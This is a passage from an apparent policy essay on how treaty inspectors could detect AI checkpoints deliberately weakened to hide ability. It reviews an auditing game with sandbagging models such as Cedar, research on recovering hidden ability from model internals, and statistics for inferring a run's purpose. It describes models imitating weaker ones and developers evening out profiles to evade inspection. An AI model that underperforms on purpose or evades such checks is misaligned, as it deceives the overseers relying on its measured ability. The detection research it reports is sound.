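The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two weakened models. The percentages it gave may exaggerate its confidence, because the scoring rule rewarded extreme answers, but its judgements were still poor.

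Reading transcripts misled the blue team in both directions. Cedar imitated a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked like ordinary mistakes by a weaker model. Baobab's mistakes were genuine but looked deliberate. An AI tool the team used to read transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was almost exactly half. Prompting didn't reliably distinguish Cedar from benign models either. Several of them gained more from new prompts than Cedar did, and some improved after prompts unrelated to the task.

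The best evidence in phase one came from probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate whether a model's internal values resemble those seen when it makes dishonest statements. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on the result.

In phase two, for each test, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of Anthropic's Claude solving a task the model found hard. Cedar's scores rose sharply on test after test, always passing the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking challenges, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming tasks instead, saw no improvement on the hacking tasks, and wrongly became less suspicious. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, its score on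 those tasks rose by about 35 points.

In both models, one correct demonstration of the right kind of task was enough to recover the full hidden ability. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered nothing and usually lowered their scores. An inspector who receives a helpful-only version should therefore still fine-tune it. The Oak result also means inspectors looking for hidden research ability need demonstrations of research, since examples of ordinary programming may not unlock it.

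### Why recovering ability is easier than proving concealment

Inspectors can recover an ability by raising the checkpoint's score, but to prove that someone hid it, they also have to show that an honest model would not have improved as much under the same training. The benign models in the game improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions after training on one demonstration, and the trusted Llama model gained ten points on some of the reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to near 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

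Such gains can have innocent causes. A demonstration may show the model what form of answer the test expects. The model may not have been well elicited before, and the red team's training had slightly damaged some of the benign models. The blue team may also have inflated the gains by keeping whichever stage of training improved the test result most, since picking the best of many noisy results makes any model look better. Inspectors can avoid this by choosing the stage on practice tasks and measuring the gain on others.

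The size of the gain is a poor guide to how much ability the developer hid. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35. Most of the larger gain could have been ordinary improvement. Inspectors who reported that the developer had concealed 35 points of ability would have been wrong about the amount, even though they had correctly detected that the model was weakened.

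For many purposes the recovered score is enough. If a rival government needs to know whether the checkpoint can do a certain amount of AI research, the inspectors can report the highest valid score they obtained without explaining why the first one was lower. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any underperformance, and they treat detecting it as a harder problem. An accusation of cheating needs more evidence, such as a training record of a step that suppressed the skill, an admission from the developer's staff, or a smaller gain in an older model given the same training.

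The game was too small to establish a detection rate. Both weakened models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and there was only one blue team. The game and the earlier trial covered ten models in total, and Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees. They also say that ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than ability a model withholds for its own reasons. All the tests had clear right answers, unlike the research in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations.

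Some of the game's rules made the blue team's job harder than a treaty inspector's. The blue team could not compare the suspect models' scores with one another, or try to work out which original model each came from. Inspectors with a series of checkpoints could make such comparisons freely. Other rules helped the blue team, such as the one that barred the red team from training its models to defeat methods that examine internal values. A government could train its models this way.

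One-demonstration training may also be impractical for the abilities that matter most here. Good example answers to open-ended research questions are hard to write, and examples written by another model may disrupt how a reasoning model works. Reinforcement learning needs no examples if inspectors can mark the results. But a model that underperforms of its own accord might fail so consistently that there are no successes to reinforce. It might also do well when it recognises that it is in training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues raise both possibilities as open problems rather than observed results.

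### Recovering ability from a model's internals

Fine-tuning can change millions of weights, so an accused developer could claim that the inspectors taught the model the skill. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller interventions that would bring out an ability the model already has.

An early method was to add random noise to the weights, in the hope that it would disrupt the suppression of an ability before it disrupted the ability itself. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that small amounts of noise raised the scores of models that researchers had told or trained to underperform. The method was much less reliable on the auditing game's models. In experiments after the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the best noise level raised scores by an average of about 9% of their starting value on tasks where a model was hiding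 ability and about 4% on tasks where it was performing well, a difference that could hardly support an inspector's finding.

The Elicitation Game (Hofstätter et al., 2025) then made the locks harder to break. According to Taylor and colleagues, the paper used circuit breaking, a form of retraining that disrupts a model's internal representations. Fine-tuning could still recover the hidden ability, but steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal state as it runs, failed on these models.

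*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) tries to locate where in the model the suppression happens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer reads and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The paper proposes that early layers encode, along one direction in this stream, that the model should underperform, and that a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. If so, an inspector who resets that direction between the two steps should get the honest answer.

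They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which they had weakened by instructions, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. They measured recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 90% honestly, 10% when locked and 86% after the edit, the edit has recovered 76 of the 80 lost points, or 95%. Resetting a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models weakened by the first three methods, with a median recovery of 96%. Resetting any single layer of the circuit-broken models failed. Tan and colleagues restored full ability in all three of those models by reusing the internal values that the model computes when it reads its password. The exact password made little difference.

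An inspector would have trouble using either method, because both need a recording of the model behaving honestly. The same team's September paper, *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), presents a method that needs only some questions with known answers and access to the model's internals.

1. For each question, they record the scores that the locked model gives to the four possible answers, and set a target in which the correct answer scores highest.
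2. They look for one vector, a list of 3,584 numbers in one of the models, that they can add at a single layer for every question to move the scores towards the targets.
3. They compute a matrix, J, that describes how a small change in the vector changes the answer scores. At each step they solve J × (change in the vector) = (wanted change in the scores).
4. They keep only the five directions in which the vector affects the scores most, because the others are likely to fit the chosen questions and not carry over to new ones.

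A very small edit, made using 40 labelled questions, raised the average accuracy of six locked models on new questions from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning, which changed about three thousand times as many numbers, reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. Because the edit is so small, its success is better evidence than fine-tuning would give that the ability was already there, although inspectors should first try the same edit on a model they know to be weak.

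But recovering the ability did not show how the lock worked. The vector that Tan and colleagues found was nearly at right angles to the direction that separates honest from locked behaviour. An inspector could restore the ability this way and still not know who suppressed it or how.

Fine-tuning had mixed results in a November paper. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. They mapped which heads tended to vary together, once when the model answered honestly and once when it was told to underperform. Connections within groups of heads were weaker under sandbagging in all sixteen comparisons, across four models. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered some of the ability and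 lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 points.

A version that adjusts those heads with a little training did better, reaching about 52% accuracy on two password-locked models, while full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18%. Showing the models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as the new method or better, giving 58% and 51%. Fine-tuning did much worse here than in the auditing game. The number of examples, the type of question and the way the models were locked may all have contributed. Niyigaba and colleagues also found that fine-tuning results varied between runs, by as much as 17 points either side of the average on one of these models. Inspectors should therefore repeat the training several times and also try simple methods such as solved examples.

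Every result in this line of work comes from models that researchers weakened on purpose for the experiments. The researchers usually knew what an unlocked model would score, and they mostly used multiple-choice questions or short problems. The models were also much smaller than the frontier systems that a treaty would cover. The experiments support giving inspectors the right to fine-tune a checkpoint and examine its internals. But inspectors who recover no extra capability can't yet treat that as proof that nothing is hidden, especially when the capability in question is doing research that takes days.

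### Cross-checks that need no access to internals

If a developer refuses to let inspectors see a model's internals, or if the methods above disagree, inspectors can still compare the checkpoint's score with other things they know.

Sometimes a checkpoint's answers suggest that it has been weakened. Random guessing should get about 25% right on questions with four options. The locked models in *Activation Flow* averaged 5%, which requires identifying some of the right answers and avoiding them. An unusual pattern of choices can be another sign. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a small model that chose option E or F in 58% of its answers when told to underperform. Shuffling the options would show whether a model was choosing by position. These checks take almost no effort, but they catch only crude underperformance.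 Cedar imitated a real weaker model, and a sufficiently capable model could match an honest model's accuracy and spread of answers.

#### Continuity across successive checkpoints

Inspectors can give the same tasks, with the same elicitation, to several consecutive checkpoints. Suppose three checkpoints from the last month of the invented run solve 40%, 52% and then 31% of a set of research tasks, while their scores in writing and general knowledge hold steady. The developer should be able to say which training step caused the drop. Inspectors can then repeat that segment of the run and read the data used in it.

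Scores also fall without deliberate weakening, as Olmo 3's maths score did by eight points. With 200 tasks and scores around 50%, the standard error of the difference between two separate tests is about five points, so a fall of eight points could easily be noise, but a fall of 21 points could not. Inspectors who compare twenty skills will also find one or two suspicious falls by chance.

This check works best when the developer has committed to every saved checkpoint before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose. The developer then can't weaken a single checkpoint for inspection without creating a mismatch with the record. It would have to suppress the capability during the training run itself, and the training data might reveal that.

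The continuity check fails if the suppression began early, because every later checkpoint is weak and the series looks smooth. It also fails if the model underperforms whenever it recognises a test. The check cannot reveal training that has not happened yet. If the developer postpones the last stage of training, the scores rise normally up to the final checkpoint that the inspectors see.

#### Scores expected from the computation spent

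Larger training runs usually produce better models. Inspectors could fit a curve to the scores of known models against the computation used to train them, then use it to estimate the score expected from the declared run. If the curve predicts 60% and models that haven't been weakened usually score within eight percentage points of it, a checkpoint that scores 35% needs an explanation. This comparison can reveal suppression that affects every checkpoint, which checking for continuity between checkpoints would miss.

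Uncertainty about the amount of computation has a fairly small effect on the expected score. Suppose ten times as much computation usually adds 20 points. The 50% gap between declared and actual operations that Scher and Thiergart describe would then shift the expected score by only 20 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 3.5 points.

Differences in training matter much more. R1-Zero gained more than 60 points on a mathematics contest from a stage of reinforcement learning that used little computation, so two checkpoints that nobody has weakened can differ by that much with almost the same total computation. Inspectors should compare base models with base models and finished models with finished models. Even then, a checkpoint can score low because its developer trains less efficiently than others or because the run went wrong.

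Yew shows the risk of relying on expectations of this kind. It was a small model padded to look larger, and the blue team found it suspicious partly because the team expected a more capable model. A state that had wasted its computing budget could similarly be accused of hiding a breakthrough.

How well this check works also depends on which abilities the developer weakened. If it suppressed many, as with Cedar, the whole checkpoint scores poorly for the computation used to train it. But if it suppressed only AI research ability, the model's scores on general tests and text prediction could still match the curve. Inspectors would then need an expected score for research tasks, which requires results from several comparable models on the same secret tasks. The check can also miss a developer that holds back training. If the developer declares that post-training has barely begun, inspectors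 would expect a low score for the computation used.

#### Comparison with the product customers use

Repeating the tests on the product once it is on sale, and comparing the results, can expose a weakened checkpoint as well as a substituted one. Customers won't pay for a weakened product, so the developer has to restore any ability it wants to sell. The comparison is therefore useful whether the developer suppressed an ability or held back some of the training. Inspectors should buy through ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise as theirs, since it could otherwise give them a weaker version.

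Inspectors must also allow for innocent reasons why the product and the checkpoint might score differently. The product may include better tools or filters that block some requests, and it may change after release. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. Inspectors should therefore record the date and version of each test, and run the product in their own harness wherever the developer's service allows it. If the product still beats the checkpoint by a wide margin, they can ask the developer for the record of any training done between the two and check whether it accounts for the gain.

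The comparison can't be made until the model is released, and it covers only what the developer sells. A company could sell an office assistant with weak research skills and keep a stronger version for its own staff. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests may also underperform when a customer's request looks like a test, so inspectors would need to give it realistic work and not just repeat the test questions.

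The check fails altogether for a model that is never sold. A rival fears this case most, since a developer with a working research-automation model might have good reason to keep it to itself. Only the developer's researchers would then use the model, and inspectors could compare its test scores with the work it does for those researchers. If a checkpoint failed to repair a training program during the inspection, but internal records showed the same weights repairing such programs every day, the test result would be false or badly elicited. Inspectors would need access like METR's at Anthropic to see those records, and the developer could still withhold or edit them.

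A treaty could also allow inspectors to return without notice and test whatever model the developer's research teams are using. A signed hash from the chips running the model would show whether it had changed since the inspection, and new tests would show by how much. This would catch held-back training within weeks if the model was still running on chips the inspectors knew about.

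## Inferring purpose from the pattern of scores

Suppose the inspectors in the invented case have tested the final checkpoint, found no sign that anyone weakened it, and recorded a high score on their secret research tasks. Their government wants to know whether the run was really meant to produce an office and programming assistant. A research-automation run would probably produce a high score, but an honest commercial run might too. The score helps answer this only if one kind of run is more likely to produce it than the other.

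### Comparing two explanations of a score

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of the score if the run is for research automation, divided by the probability of the same score if the run is commercial:

likelihood ratio = P(score, if research automation) / P(score, if commercial)

A ratio above 1 makes research automation more likely than it was before the test, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. A government updates its view by multiplying its odds by the ratio:

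odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the rival government expects one research-automation run for every twenty commercial runs. Its starting odds that a run is for research automation are then 1 to 20, a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. If 90% of research-automation runs and 80% of commercial runs would score high, the likelihood ratio for a high score is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A high score therefore changes the odds to 1.125 to 20 and raises the probability to 5.3%. If only 5% of commercial runs would score high, the ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18, and the probability rises to 47%.

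Counting 210 imaginary runs gives the same answers.

| | 80% of commercial runs score high | 5% of commercial runs score high |
|---|---|---|
| Research-automation runs with a high score | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Commercial runs with a high score | 160 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Probability that a high scorer is a research-automation run | 9/169 = 5.3% | 9/19 = 47% |

The checkpoint's score is the same in both columns. Only the performance of other companies' models differs, but that difference could determine whether a government attacks. The government in the earlier example, which would attack at any probability above 10%, would attack the run in the second case but not in the first.

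Governments will start with different odds. One that thought the two explanations equally likely would move from 50% to 53% in the first case and to 95% in the second. Inspectors can't settle what those starting odds should be, so they should report the likelihood ratio and the two rates it is calculated from, and let each government apply its own odds.

Evaluators can estimate how often commercial runs score high by giving the same tasks to models already on the market. The rate for research-automation runs is largely guesswork, because nobody has a collection of known ones to test. The guess matters less when the commercial rate is high, because no rate can exceed 100%. If 80% of commercial runs score high, the ratio of the research-automation rate to the commercial rate can't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. Even if every research-automation run scored high, a high score would raise the probability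 of research automation only to 5.9%.

Inspectors could learn more from the exact score than from whether it passes a mark. Perhaps 80% of commercial runs pass the mark but only 2% reach a score of 95%, while 20% of research-automation runs reach it. A score of 95% would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of research automation and raise the probability of that purpose to 33%. But small rates are hard to establish. If inspectors test thirty commercial models and none reaches 95%, the true commercial rate could still be almost 10%, which would reduce the ratio to about 2.

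### How much research commercial models already do

Nobody has measured the share of commercial runs that would score high on a treaty's research tasks, but the evidence suggests that for the largest general-purpose models it is much closer to 80% than to 5%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same month, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its commercial flagship. Its researchers rely heavily on coding agents, and the company links a record number of experiments per researcher partly to wider use of Codex, an agent it also sells. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August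 the median researcher who used such agents consumed over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users consumed over $7,000.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index meant to measure how much of the company's research Claude does. The index rates each kind of task from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" a task at level 4, when it completes most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's research and development work was at level 4, and more than 90% was at least at level 3, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction. None was at level 5.

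These figures are not independent. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If that model rated its own maker's work too generously, it would inflate the index. But if the ratings were equally generous throughout the year, that bias would be a weaker explanation for the rise from about 1% earlier in the year.

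How much this work speeds up the research is less certain. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026) fitted several economic models to the code figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as good as before, and notes that others at METR disagree.

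METR's staff at Anthropic could examine the acceleration of AI R&D from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So outsiders can't yet check the size of the acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing benchmarks can't adequately measure automated AI research, and that the other evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

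To estimate how often an honest commercial run would score high, inspectors need to know whether models built for sale have the tested skills. They don't need to know the size of the acceleration. Developers' own use of these models is good evidence that they have the skills. Customers also pay for these skills. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. A company that wanted only to compete in that market would still have to train its model in these skills.

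How often commercial models score high depends on which research skill the inspectors test. Both companies say that people still choose the direction of research, and high-level planning remained rare in OpenAI's record of what its agents do. High scores on tests of planning research should therefore be much less common among commercial models than high scores on tests of debugging or speeding up code.

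The rate also changes quickly. A checkpoint that made Anthropic's training code run twenty times as fast would have far outperformed the company's May 2025 model but fallen well short of its April 2026 model. An inspectorate that kept using the 2025 comparison would treat an ordinary result as highly suspicious. To avoid this, it would have to test current commercial models before each inspection, or at least every few months.

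The likelihood ratio also depends on what the developer declared. If the government in the invented case had declared a model for generating video, a high score on AI research would be unexpected and the ratio would be large. It actually declared an assistant for office work and programming, which inspectors should expect to score well. A precise declaration is therefore easier to test than the single word "commercial".

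Calculating a likelihood ratio also assumes that the two kinds of run are separate, but the leading developers' plans make this doubtful. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Sam Altman described the automated intern and a fully capable AI researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028, as the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI also makes its money by selling models. If one run serves both aims, evaluators can't tell from a test which is the main one, because the company would train much the same model for either.

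### Why scores tend to rise together

Inspectors usually have scores on many tests, so they can examine the pattern of scores as well as their level. Even if most leading models do well at research tasks, few may do much better at research than at everything else. Such a profile might suggest that the developer trained the model specifically for research. This pattern can arise only if a developer can raise one skill without raising all the others.

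Principal component analysis is a standard way to measure how closely skills vary together. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum, at right angles to the first, that captures the most remaining variation. For ten standardised tests that all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + 9r)/10, which is 10% if the tests are uncorrelated and 73% if r is 0.7.

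*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. The first component, which Epoch calls general capability, captured about half the variation. Its weights on the benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on science questions, programming, mathematics and games.

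Epoch compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape to see which were more than noise. Only the second reached even borderline significance. It had large positive weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as carrying out office tasks or operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

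Epoch's analysis leaves room for specialisation, but it should be read with caution. Many models lacked scores on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases, which may have smoothed away some real differences. The second component may also look different among the models of late 2026, because the most Claude-like model in the list is from 2024 and the newest models named at either end are Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

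*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even more dominant general factor. The paper applied factor analysis, a related method for finding hidden quantities that explain the scores, to the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. The paper also adapted a visual reasoning test from psychology, and results on that test had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This comparison covered only ten models, but it suggests that a set of similar benchmarks can make models look more uniform than they are.

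Part of the uniformity comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Inspectors who compared a checkpoint only with models of its own generation would probably see more unevenness, and their comparison would be more useful.

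In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. His statistical model, which separates size from ability, fitted the scores of openly released models better than ordinary factor analysis did. If he is right, a strong general factor doesn't prove that a single ability underlies every task. Large models may do better on everything simply because their developers had the resources to train them more.

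A common factor also means that counting each test as independent evidence can mislead inspectors. In the case where 5% of commercial runs score high, inspectors who ran two research tests might multiply the likelihood ratios, getting 18 × 18 = 324, and report a probability of 94%. That would be correct only if the results were independent within each kind of run. If every model that does well on the first test also does well on the second, in both commercial and research-automation runs, the second result adds no evidence and the probability is still 47%.

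### Two readings of general capability

Epoch describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer's only option is to raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and a developer has to work on each one. Scores still rise together, because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all the abilities.

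The difference matters to inspectors because in a deep world they would have almost no specialisation to find. A research-automation run and a commercial run of equal size would produce models with the same profile, and any unevenness would be noise. In a contingent world, inspectors could learn something about what a developer had paid for if its model was unusually good at research, although the developer might have paid for that ability in order to sell it.

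Epoch points out that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. It takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agent work and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries may be better evidence, since they would have little need for these if every skill improved together. But the spending could also fit a deep world if training on one industry's tasks improves a model at tasks from many others.

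Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training, and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. An inspectorate with its own secret tests could do this on dozens of models before its first inspection. If scores on even the strangest tests followed general capability closely, the inspectorate should expect to learn little about a training run's purpose from the shape of its score profile. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult, because outsiders rarely know what is in a developer's training data.

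The real world is probably somewhere between the two. If so, inspectors may be able to detect heavy specialisation, but they should expect many false alarms. The best documented example of specialisation comes from commercial models. Epoch's second component separates these models by their skill as agents, which is also the skill a research-automation run would most need.

### Comparing the research score with an expected score

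Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the framework behind Epoch's index, and inspectors could adapt it to look for specialisation. It gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicts each score from the difference:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The formula describes an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and α sets how steeply the score rises from there. If α is 1 and the model's capability is 0.4 above the difficulty, the expected score is 60%. If the model actually scores 75%, the 15-point difference is its residual, the part of the score that general capability doesn't account for.

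Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and then compared the scores with the curve's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic had optimised its models more for code and Google more for work with images. Inspectors should be wary of claiming much more about a developer they distrust, since this conclusion was modest even though the companies' priorities were already public.

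For a checkpoint, the test would have these steps:

1. Before the inspection, the inspectorate chooses its research tasks and a separate set of general tests. It keeps programming and AI research out of the general set, since a specialised model would otherwise raise its own expected score.
2. It runs both sets on several dozen commercial models of about the same age, with the elicitation it will use on the checkpoint.
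3. It fits a curve that gives the expected research score at each level of general capability.
4. The inspectors test the checkpoint on both sets and calculate its residual.
5. They find out how often commercial models have a residual at least that large, estimate how often research-automation runs would, and divide the second rate by the first.

The test works best on a finished model. A base model would score near zero on the research tasks whatever its developer had planned, and the curve is too flat near 0% or 100% to allow a large residual. If inspectors also have a checkpoint from earlier in post-training that can do some of the tasks, they can see when the residual appeared. If it grew a lot during a short stage of reinforcement learning, they would know which training records to read first.

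How large a residual must be to be informative depends on how well the curve fits. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, meaning the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation, and 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25. If commercial models' research scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the curve has an R² of 0.81, the residuals have a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 9 points. If the residuals also follow a bell curve, roughly one general-purpose commercial model in twenty would beat its expected score by 15 points or more.

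A new set of secret research tasks would at first have few scores to fit, so the real margin of error would be wider. Using a public programming test instead, because many scores exist for it, would be a mistake. Ho and colleagues found that general capability predicted METR's time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, but that predictions based on SWE-bench Verified alone were worse than guessing the average. A model can be specialised for one kind of programming test without being unusually good at long tasks.

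### Innocent specialisation

Suppose the checkpoint beats its expected research score by 15 points, as 60% of research-automation runs but only 5% of commercial runs would. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and the rival government's probability that the run is for research automation rises from 4.8% to 37.5%. This result looks much more informative than the high score did.

But the 5% applies to general-purpose commercial models, and some developers specialise for business reasons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the best models are converging, with four companies close together at the top of a ranking based on human votes. It also finds that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. A company that can't lead in general capability therefore has a good reason to try to lead in programming.

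Suppose a quarter of commercial runs specialise in agent work and programming, and 60% of those also beat their expected research scores by 15 points. The commercial rate is then 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 60%, or 18.75%. The likelihood ratio falls to 3.2, and the probability that the run is meant to automate research falls to about 14%. Finding a larger residual would not solve this problem, because if a quarter of commercial runs have the same distribution of residuals as research-automation runs, the ratio can never exceed 4, which would give a probability of about 17%. The government in the earlier example would attack at 10%, so it would still attack at 14%, even though the run would be six times as likely to be commercial as not.

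Inspectors can improve the comparison by predicting the research score from programming ability as well as general capability. A checkpoint might score 15 points above the prediction based on general capability alone. If it scores only 3 points above the prediction that includes programming ability, its programming skill explains most of the lead, and the developer's declared aim of building a programming assistant is enough to explain that skill. If it is still 12 points ahead, the developer seems to have worked on something more specific, such as choosing experiments or training other models.

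This correction can remove part of what inspectors are looking for, because programming makes up much of AI research and a research-automation run could have specialised in it too. It also doesn't account for a company that trains a model on AI research to sell that model to other AI developers. Inspectors could ask such a company for evidence of customers, which is easier to check than its intent.

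### Evening out the profile

A developer that knows about the test could also train its research model in commercial skills, which would raise the research score that inspectors expect without changing the actual score. If better results on writing, office work and general knowledge raised the expected score from 60% to 70%, a checkpoint that scored 75% on research would have a residual of five points instead of 15. It would look like an ordinary, broadly capable commercial model.

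In a deep world, the model's profile would already be even, so the developer wouldn't have to do anything. In a contingent world, the developer would have to pay for each extra skill, but a state that had spent heavily on the main run could probably afford that. It could also recover some of the cost by selling the model. The developer would then have a real product and real customers to show the inspectors, and its declaration would be partly true.

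Secret general tests offer some protection against a developer that improves only the skills it expects inspectors to measure. Its checkpoint would do well on familiar office tasks and worse on unfamiliar ones that need the same abilities. But ordinary developers also train for well-known benchmarks, so this pattern would not by itself show an attempt to deceive.

Inspectors should therefore give limited weight to an even profile. With the rates above, 40% of research-automation runs and about 81% of commercial runs would have a residual below 15 points. Such a residual would halve the odds that a run is for research automation, reducing the probability from 4.8% to 2.4%. If developers evened out the profiles of half the research-automation runs that would otherwise stand out, 70% of research-automation runs would have a residual below 15 points, and the probability would fall only to 4.1%.

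### Clearing a run and accusing its owner

A model needs research ability to automate research, but that ability is also useful for much else. A low score can therefore count strongly against the feared explanation, that the run is meant to automate research, while a high score is also compatible with an ordinary commercial purpose. If 80% of commercial runs score high, the likelihood ratio of research automation to commercial purpose is at most 1.25 for a high score. For a low score, the ratio can approach zero if research-automation runs almost never score low.

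| Research-automation runs with a low score | Commercial runs with a low score | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5% |

The bottom row applies only if inspectors are good at elicitation, have a finished checkpoint and can largely rule out concealment. If one research-automation run in five would score low because of weak elicitation or a weakened checkpoint, a low score has no value as evidence. Spending on better elicitation therefore helps inspectors rule out research automation more than it helps them detect it.

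A low score is stronger evidence that a checkpoint poses little immediate danger of a recursion than that its developer wasn't trying to automate research. The developer may have tried and failed. Inspectors should therefore limit their conclusion to the checkpoint's immediate danger, because the developer might try again with a better method.

The larger limitation is that few of the runs that worry a rival will score low. In the first example, four in five commercial runs score high, so the test can't clear them even if their owners are honest. The remaining fifth would probably be smaller or less advanced models, which a rival had less reason to fear. In the invented case, the inspectors will most likely find that the leading programming assistant scores high, which would leave their government almost as uncertain as before.

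Inspectors could set a harder test that commercial models still fail. Both papers in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues failed, and the companies also report that models are weak at choosing what to study. If a checkpoint planned and finished several good research projects alone, no commercial model would be easily comparable, and the likelihood ratio might be large. The checkpoint could still belong to a commercial developer that reached this capability first. OpenAI has publicly set a date for an automated researcher, so inspectors who found one in an OpenAI checkpoint in 2028 would have confirmed the company's stated plan. The model's capabilities would be alarming whichever product the company had declared.

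Inspectors can report that a checkpoint is strong at research, that it is stronger than its general capability would predict, and how many commercial models show the same pattern. None of these findings establishes what the owner intends. Evidence from outside the tests would better separate the two explanations, especially the division of computing power that Anthropic has begun to publish, the measures of research spending and researchers' time proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), and the developer's contracts, release plans and staff testimony.

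## Whether capability or intent should trigger treaty obligations

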